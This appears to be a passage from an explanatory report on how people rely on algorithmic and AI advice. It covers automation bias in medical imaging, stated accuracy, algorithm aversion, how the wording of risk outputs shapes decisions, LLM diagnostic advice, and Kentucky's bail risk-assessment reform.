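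These percentages compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not readings made with and without an aid, so the difference between them combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), good suggestions added 20 percentage points and bad ones took away 40. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and may not predict how they would use a real product.

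In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed brain scans from 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read the same scans without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the last result is weak evidence that the AI's mistakes don't influence experts.

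The 7% in the pathology study is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the mammography figures cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the pathologists were less easily misled. The two studies had similar findings on experience. Pathologists with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those more confident in their unaided estimates, though the effect of confidence was small.

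### The accuracy people hear about and the accuracy they see

The more accurate a model is, the more weight its predictions deserve. Someone new to a model has to rely on what others say about its accuracy. The stated accuracy may be modest, like the 68% in the bail experiment, or high, like the 95% that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants in their Dutch experiments.

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a model's stated accuracy affects behaviour. They recruited 1,994 online workers to predict whether people who had been on a speed date would want to see their partner again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some had no information about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

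These figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that achieved these accuracies on 500 other speed daters but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Every participant therefore received the same advice, so any difference between the groups came from the stated accuracy.

Stated accuracy significantly affected how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. It still had an effect, though a smaller one, after participants learned halfway through that the model had correctly predicted 80% of the first 20 dates. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference.

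It was reasonable for people to keep giving some weight to the stated accuracy, because it came from a test on a much larger set of cases and 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. One that is right 70% of the time will get 16 or more right about 24% of the time, so a score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with either figure.

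In a follow-up, Yin and colleagues varied how often the model was right in the first half. When it was always right, the stated accuracy continued to affect participants' trust. When it was right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated figure was. People seem to have compared the model's results with their own and trusted it more if it had done better. The exception was when the model did much worse than its stated accuracy had led them to expect.

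This suggests that experience can correct an exaggerated claim if people get feedback. Participants received a clear summary after 20 cases. Judges get slower and less complete feedback, so stated accuracy may influence them for much longer. Even an honestly measured accuracy figure may be misleading, because a model can perform worse on the people it is used on in practice than on its test data.

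Explaining the number better may not solve this. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. Vaccaro and Waldo had a similar result when they gave some participants a written warning that studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. These participants were right 53.5% of the time, not significantly different from the 51.0% among those who saw the scores without the warning.

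### A description of testing, without a number

Officials often hear only that a system has been thoroughly tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied the effect of such descriptions on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

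Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. The researchers call these high and low confidence, but participants saw no estimate of how sure the adviser was about a particular aircraft.

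The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% against 11.4%). Whether the advice came from an AI or a human had no significant effect on either group. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the exact levels.

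Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was just as likely to be wrong under either description, and participants had no way of knowing that. The same habit would make cadets more vulnerable to a supplier that overstated how well it had tested its product.

The cadets were also less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. For rounds where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated the rates at 8% and 18% after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

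Military education may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not assign people to West Point at random. The public survey took place in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, even from a source they doubt. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, but it cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

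The paper also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably misleading because it counts anyone who did not switch to the correct answer, apparently including people who were right from the start. Someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer would then be counted as rejecting its advice. The number of rounds suggests that these people were included. The 702 participants had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 of those rounds should have had advice. The paper counts 1,592, far more than if it had included only rounds where the person and the AI disagreed.

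### Aversion and appreciation

A 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey popularized the idea of algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's, either their own or another participant's. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

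Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The algorithm also had more influence when participants predicted the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

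The findings conflict less than their names suggest. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, groups given no information about past performance also chose the algorithm more often than the human. Aversion appeared after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues' participants never saw any mistakes.

People tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than suspicious of algorithms. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people, using materials from the 2015 paper. Some participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, while others chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate.

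How researchers measure reliance can also change what they conclude. Someone who gives an algorithm a weight of 0.45 might well choose their own estimate if they had to pick one, and would then appear to have rejected the algorithm completely.

Whether people show appreciation or aversion toward an algorithm also depends on the standard of comparison. They showed appreciation in preferring the algorithm to human advice. But they showed aversion in giving its advice of 163 pounds a weight of only 0.45, when it deserved much more because it was the average of 415 guesses and only one pound from the truth.

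Many of Yin and colleagues' participants trusted the model more after learning that it was wrong 20% of the time, apparently because they had done worse themselves. They saw only a total, with no feedback on individual predictions, which may have made the mistakes less vivid. The kind of mistake may also affect how people see a model. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), participants saw aids that made the mistakes most people would make as more accurate, useful and predictable than aids that made mistakes few people would. In one example, about nine in ten participants expected each of two defendants to reoffend, but only one did. An aid made a human-like mistake if it predicted that the other defendant would reoffend, but not if it failed to predict that the actual reoffender would.

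Experience can make people rely on algorithms too little. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues gave advice to national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. The experienced radiologists in the mammography study benefited from relying less on the aid because the researchers had deliberately given them wrong suggestions. With a more accurate aid, relying on it less could lead to more errors.

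## The same prediction worded as a flag, a category, a probability or an instruction

The same model output can be worded as a warning that a caller may be violent or as an instruction to send the police. Officials may decide differently depending on which one they read, even if they are handling the same case and think the model equally accurate.

### The crisis-hotline experiment

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of wording on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in mental health emergencies, and had to send either medical help or the police for each one. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. They also randomly varied whether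 a summary described the man as Caucasian or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group received no AI advice. The other four saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model, worded either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model's recommendation was medical help, the flag groups saw no flag. The biased model was much more likely to suggest the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. Participants were supposed to call the police only when they expected violence, so a flag implied the same action as an instruction to call the police.

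Adam and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, so a value of 1 means no difference. If clinicians sent the police to 30% of Caucasian men (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they sent the police to about 40% of African-American men.

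| Participants and advice | Odds ratio for African-American men, compared with Caucasian men (95% interval) | Odds ratio for Muslim men, compared with men whose religion was not mentioned (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, no advice | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Clinicians, biased instructions | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Clinicians, biased flags | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
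| Non-experts, no advice | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Non-experts, biased instructions | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Non-experts, biased flags | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts were detectably more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups were more likely to do so when given biased instructions, but not detectably so when given biased flags.

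That last result is weak for clinicians and African-American men. The difference between 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags could easily be due to chance, because the interval with flags runs up to 1.65. The difference for Muslim men (1.49 against 0.79) is harder to attribute to chance. The best evidence that wording matters comes from a separate analysis of adherence. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it flagged the call instead, the ratio was 0.87, and there was no detectable effect.

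Flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model. Its instructions to call the police raised clinicians' odds of doing so by a factor of 2.74, and its flags raised them by a factor of 1.57. For non-experts, the figures were 2.87 and 1.18, and the second could be due to chance. A clinician who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time would do so about 54% of the time with the instructions and 40% with the flags. So weaker wording appears to make people follow both good and bad advice less often. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often the model is wrong. The experiment couldn't measure the quality of decisions because its calls had no correct answers.

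It is unclear why clinicians gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags but none to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might be less likely to ignore a model with a subtler bias.

The experiment has other limits. The summaries stated race openly, which may have put participants on their guard. Adam and colleagues accept that a name or an accent might have revealed biases that their summaries did not. The calls were hypothetical, so a bad decision hurt nobody. The model was GPT-2, already outdated in 2021, which the researchers had deliberately biased with 2,000 short example sentences. Its age matters little for comparing the wordings, because participants saw only a one-line message. But a current model would often add a paragraph of reasons, which might change how people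 respond.

### Percentages, frequencies and the chance of no harm

An official who sees a flag learns that a risk is high enough to mention. An official who sees a probability also learns how high the risk is, but people respond differently to the same probability depending on how it is written.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, 2000) studied psychiatrists and psychologists who assess whether patients with mental disorders are likely to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient, "Mr. Jones." Some read that 20 out of every 100 patients similar to him would commit an act of violence, and others that patients similar to him had a 20% chance of doing so. Of those who read the frequency, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% of those who read the percentage (Slovic, Peters and colleagues,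 *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, 2005).

The researchers think this happens because a frequency makes people picture the violent patients. In follow-up studies, percentages brought to mind one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone, while frequencies produced images such as "Some guy going crazy and killing someone". Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein found the same habit in a 1994 experiment with trivial stakes. People could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean, and many chose a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

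Whether 41% or 21% is closer to the right share of refusals depends on how one weighs a patient's freedom against other people's safety. But two hospitals with identical patients and equally good predictions could detain very different numbers of people because their forms word the predictions differently.

The form can also affect the estimate an expert gives. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor had 409 clinicians read case summaries and judge each patient's likelihood of harming someone within six months. Those whose answer scale had more options for small probabilities gave lower estimates, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. Clinicians also gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, but they rated a patient as more dangerous when they had expressed the same likelihood as a frequency. Only 28% of the clinicians who received the questionnaire returned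 it, so the respondents may not be typical.

*Communicating Violence Risk* (2002), a later survey of 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work, suggests that the effect is not universal. The psychologists made more cautious decisions when the risk was stated as a frequency, and also when the violence was described vividly, which fits the idea that mental images are responsible. But both effects appeared only among psychologists who worked in forensic facilities. Familiarity with violent patients may make violence easier to picture, in which case experience would increase the effect of wording.

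A 20% chance of violence can also be stated as an 80% chance of no violence. *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions* (Scurich and John, 2011) examined how such framing affects decisions to hold people in hospital against their will. Medical risks can be framed in the same way. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (2013), participants who saw only the chance of dying from each treatment were less inclined to choose surgery than those who saw the chance of surviving or those who saw both figures.

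If the same thing happens in bail hearings, APPR's advice to describe PSA scores as a likelihood of success would lead judges to release more people. That may well be a good policy, but choosing the wording would then be a decision about release policy as well as about clarity.

One practical response is to give the same figure in more than one form. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) describes the design of a way to tell people their risk of dying from the disease. The researchers used percentages throughout but translated one of them into a frequency, hoping to balance the impressions the two forms give. Printed risk scores can easily do the same, although officials would have more to read.

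### Labels and cut-offs

When a risk score reaches an official as a category, people just above a cut-off can look very different from people just below it, even though their risks are almost the same.

On the Kentucky checklist, 6 to 13 points counted as moderate and 14 or more as high. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of misconduct is 10% for a defendant with no points and rises by two percentage points with each point. A defendant with 13 points then has a 36% chance and one with 14 has a 38% chance, but the judge hears only "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second. A judge who pictures the middle of each category will put the first defendant's chance at 29% and the second's at 48%, a difference of 19 percentage points instead of two.

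The larger difference between defendants with 6 and 13 points (22% against 36%) disappears. After the 2011 law added recommendations, a defendant could also lose the recommendation of release because of one wrongly recorded answer on the checklist.

Some laws attach consequences directly to a cut-off score. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) cites Virginia's statute on sexually violent predators, which names an instrument and the score a person must reach before the process of committing them can continue. The process stops for anyone who scores lower, without anyone having to decide how dangerous "high risk" is.

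When a label goes to a person, its meaning depends on who reads it. *What Is My Cancer Risk?* (2009) notes that "small" can mean 2% to one person and 10% to another. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (2021), which concerns tools for assessing people convicted of sexual offences, says that similar tools may put the same person in different categories, and that even when the tools give the same label, "high risk", professionals may interpret it very differently. Many users still prefer labels to numbers.

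*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), which presents an updated tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, roughly supports giving officials numbers instead of risk bands. It points out that bands can hide differences in risk and make predictions less precise, and it cites reporting guidelines for prediction models that favour individual probabilities.

However, the evidence that labels change decisions is mixed. In *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) gave questionnaires to 60 forensic clinicians. The clinicians disagreed about what the labels meant, and the risk they assigned to one group of violent offenders shifted when they compared it with another group. But the researchers found no effect on the clinicians' hypothetical decisions from adding a label to a numerical probability,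 though with so few participants they could have missed a modest one.

*Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019), a study of 155 former jurors, also examines beliefs and decisions separately. Jurors who heard that a defendant was a "medium risk", without a number, greatly overestimated his chance of violence, but their views on his sentence and release did not differ from those of jurors who received the information in other formats. This suggests that the jurors did not simply estimate the risk and act on the estimate. They may have relied mostly on the crime itself, or they may already have had in mind a vague level of danger that a label conveyed as well as a number did.

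In another setting, a label changed people's choices even though they were also given a number. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers told members of the public the chance that someone at a social event had symptoms, then asked whether they would attend. According to *Behavioral economic methods to inform infectious disease response*, calling a riskier activity "high risk" roughly halved the odds that people would attend (an odds ratio of 0.48), even when the stated chance was zero. Calling a safer activity "low risk" made no detectable difference. People may have been responding to something the label told them about the activity that the number did not, rather than to the word alone. Still, the result suggests that an alarming label can have more influence than a reassuring one.

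The clinicians in Hilton and colleagues' survey could rely on the probability and treat the label as redundant, but Kentucky's judges had only the label. The survey's null result therefore offers some reassurance about forms that print both a probability and a category, but little about forms that print only a category.

### Advice written by language models

A risk score takes up a line or two, while a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write a full diagnosis with reasons, possible alternatives and next steps. Fluent writing might make a wrong answer more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. The randomised trials mostly compare correct advice with faulty advice, or advice with no advice, and keep the writing style the same.

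Doctors with access to a good model do not necessarily use it well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), the 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access clearly did not always defer to it, and they would probably have done better if they had deferred more.

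Later research is more favourable to assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews from that year, which found that doctors with a language model did better on average at several diagnostic tasks than doctors without one. The size of the benefit varied widely, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. In another trial by Goh's team, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

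Two more recent trials used faulty advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

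Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the faulty set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three of the six cases where the advice was wrong, the average loss on those cases would have been about 28 points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the faulty set.

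The model's errors still harmed these doctors' performance considerably, even though they had training, could ignore the model and had other sources to check. Because the trial had no group working without AI, it shows that faulty advice is worse than correct advice, but not necessarily worse than no advice. A separate study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), did make that comparison. Incorrect AI support reduced their diagnostic accuracy well below its unaided level, while correct support made an accurate decision far more likely.

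Showing how reliable advice is likely to be can limit the damage from its errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 for six cases, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the assessments of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

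Part of that gain probably came from information that the recommendation alone did not provide. A red light meant that other models had rated that particular answer as doubtful. The trial also introduced the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it did not measure the effect of either alone.

Language models can also attach sources to their advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors who work in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the doctor saw the option a language model had chosen and the passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook. The doctor judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers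 to wrong ones.

How they responded depended heavily on whether they thought the sources supported the model:

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor initially wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, doctor initially right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

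The model was correct more often when its sources seemed to support its answer, so doctors were usually right to take a supporting source seriously. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. In 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed well supported, the doctor gave up a correct answer.

These figures don't establish that the sources caused the change. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, and doctors rated them after seeing the model's answer. A doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the sources. The numbers for wrong advice are also very small. But an earlier experiment that *AI Consilium* summarises fits the same pattern. Explanations written by a language model made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though a fair number of the explanations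 contained errors. The section on design remedies below covers explanations meant to help users catch mistakes.

Unlike a risk score, a conversational model's advice depends partly on what the user types, so the user can also influence the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested this in simulations with 61 published medical cases. The models' list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the clinician's in 65.8% of simulations when the models had not seen the clinician's reasoning, and in 93.5% when they had. For recommended next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

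Some of this is reasonable, since an expert's notes contain useful evidence. But the models also repeated harmful recommendations that clinicians had introduced, though less often when given more computing time. If a doctor explains a theory before asking for a second opinion, the model may just restate that theory, and measures of adherence would count the doctor as following the model.

### Whether a description can be neutral

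The hotline experiment seems to support using the model to describe the risk and leaving the decision to a person. The philosopher Jannik Zeiser argues in *Owning Decisions* (2024) that this doesn't leave all the value judgements to the person, because the model's classification rests on choices about what to predict, which data to use and what standard of fairness to meet. Zeiser accepts that a recommendation contains more value judgements. If a model classifies a mole as "potentially cancerous", a doctor can still remove it, watch it or leave it alone, whereas a recommendation to remove it already reflects a weighing of those options.

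In the hotline experiment, someone chose to flag the risk of violence rather than, for instance, the risk that a police visit would make a frightened man worse. Similarly, the PSA estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss court or be arrested, but not the chance that a detained defendant will lose a job. Even if everything on the printout is accurate, the judge has numbers for the dangers of release and none for the harms of detention.

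A flag also requires a threshold, which implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a hotline flags every call with at least a 20% chance of violence. Among calls at the threshold, four out of five flags will be false alarms. Flagging them makes sense only if missing one violent caller is at least four times as bad as raising one false alarm. At a threshold of 50%, the two errors would count equally. The dispatcher sees the word "flagged" in both cases and may not know how the errors were weighed. Reporting a probability avoids choosing a threshold, though someone still has to decide whether to write it as 20%, as 20 in 100 or as an 80% chance of no violence.

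Everybody relies on other people's judgements about evidence. Doctors, for example, use clinical trial results without having chosen what the trials measured. Zeiser grants this, but argues that the choices made in building a machine-learning model are often informal and hard for users to discover. A user's decision is then less fully their own. How much less depends on how well they understand the tool and whether they would endorse the values built into it.

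Flags and instructions still differ despite this objection. In the hotline experiment, the biased flags contained the same prejudice as the biased instructions, but clinicians followed the instructions much more. The objection does mean that an agency can't avoid responsibility for a model's values by removing the recommendation from the screen. Zeiser's suggested remedies include explaining those values to users and letting users adjust them. If dispatchers could choose the threshold for a flag, the decision would be more their own, but two dispatchers with different thresholds could send different help to the same caller.

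## Recommendations as defaults, and who takes the blame

Kentucky's bail reform shows how judges respond in real cases when they receive a recommendation along with a description of the risk. A law that took effect on June 8, 2011 added a recommendation of release for defendants in the low and moderate risk categories. Judges could already hear these categories, and court employees kept calculating risk the same way, so a judge who knew the category learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

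Money bail matters because many defendants cannot pay it. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500. The man could not pay it and spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants cannot pay a company a fee to post bail for them.

### The points and the cut-off

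The legislature passed the law, House Bill 463, after a decade of rapid growth in the state's jails and prisons. The law made release without money bail the default unless a defendant's risk was high. Each defendant's category depended on 12 questions:

| Question | Points for "yes" | Points for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | 0 | 2 |
| Verified, sufficient means of support? | 0 | 1 |
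| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | 7 | 0 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or a past failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour? | 2 | 0 |
| Past failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior felony convictions? | 1 | 0 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime? | 1 | 0 |
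| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a defendant has another case pending (7 points), once missed court on a misdemeanour charge (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2) and has a history of drug abuse (2). If no other answer adds points, the total is 13, the top of the moderate category. A second defendant has the same record, but the court employee cannot verify that they have a job or any other means of support. That adds one point, bringing the total to 14, the bottom of the high category. After June 2011, the judge would have heard "moderate" and a recommendation of release for the first defendant, and "high" with no recommendation for the second.

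The legislature chose 14 as the cutoff, which the formula did not require. About 90% of cases scored below 14, but before the law judges had released only 32% of defendants without money bail. According to Albright, a recommendation that matched judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The cutoff therefore made the recommendations much more lenient than judges had been, without changing anyone's estimated risk.

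### Comparing defendants across the date and across the cut-off

Albright analysed more than 130,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011, when Kentucky adopted this version of the checklist, to June 30, 2013, just before the PSA replaced it. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because the mix of defendants would otherwise have changed at the same time as the recommendation.

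High-risk defendants provide a check on whether judges became more lenient in the summer of 2011 for some unrelated reason, since the law recommended nothing for them. Their rate of release without money bail hardly changed. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate had been 31% before the law, and it rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50%. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13. The increase was about 15 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0, who started at 60%, and about 10 percentage points for those with a score of 13, who started at 18%.

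However, high-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, so another change in June 2011 could have affected the two groups differently. Albright therefore also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, whose risks are nearly the same. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to go free without money bail.

The recommendation explains only part of that gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for defendants just below the cut-off and "high" for those just above it, and prior felony convictions were more common in the higher group (about 60% of defendants against 40%). But both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, or about six more lenient decisions for every 100 defendants near the cut-off. Judges released only 16% of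 defendants just above the cut-off without money bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

### Judges who had ignored the categories

The subtraction works only if the categories influenced judges as much before the law as after it. They may not have, because the law also required judges to consider the category, which had been optional. If some judges began using categories in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points could come from that. Court records do not show what judges heard on the telephone, so Albright had to estimate how often they had used the categories.

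The other cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, made this possible because the category changes there from moderate to low but the recommendation stays the same.

| Cut-off | What changes at the cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 13 and 14 points | Category and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between 5 and 6 points | Category only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

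If judges had always used the categories, the gap at the lower cut-off should have been the same in both periods. It was 7.9 points before and 9.9 after, a ratio of 0.80, so Albright estimates that judges had been using the categories in about 80% of cases.

In the other 20% of cases, hearing the category for the first time could explain some of the change at the upper cut-off. It would explain the most if the category, and not felony convictions, caused the whole 6.5-point gap that existed before the law. Since judges used the category in only 80% of cases, its effect when they did use it would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. One-fifth of that is 1.6 points, which leaves 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation. Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

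The lower figure depends on the estimate of 80%, which is rough because the data from before the law cover less than three months. The difference of 2.0 points at the lower cut-off could be due to chance. If so, judges may have been using the categories all along, and the recommendation would account for the full 6.2 points. But if they had used the categories in only half of cases, the same calculation could attribute none of the 6.2 points to the recommendation.

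A separate check avoids this problem. Albright looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had a score of 0, meaning no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions, and who made up 7% of cases. A judge who hears those facts knows that the risk is low, so the word "low" should add almost nothing. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. The check needs fewer assumptions than the estimate of 80%, although these defendants have little in common with those near the cut-off.

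### How many more people left jail

When judges release more defendants without money bail, the total number released may not rise, because a defendant who would have paid $500 and gone home may now go home without paying. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation every time.

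Judges differed greatly in how often they followed the default of release without money bail. Some followed it for more than 70% of their low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others for almost none. The median judge followed it for 37%, overriding it in nearly two-thirds of cases.

The effect also faded. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, which is close to Albright's estimate. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which used data on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases, found that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Within a couple of years, according to Stevenson and Doleac, the overall release rate was lower than before the reform. Other factors, such as a change in whom the police arrested, may have caused some of that decline. Albright's data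 end in mid-2013, so the estimate of 30% to 40% describes roughly the first two years and may not apply to later ones.

Missed court dates and crime by released defendants increased along with releases. Supporters of risk assessment had hoped for a better result. In a well-known 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm making bail decisions by itself could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime, because it would choose more accurately whom to release. Kentucky instead recommended that judges release more people.

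The leniency was also uneven. In a 2019 paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, published by the *Kentucky Law Journal*, blames the risk tools for racial disparities in the state and proposes more research, training for judges and perhaps a complete revision of the algorithm. However, after allowing for different regional trends, Stevenson found that risk assessment had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

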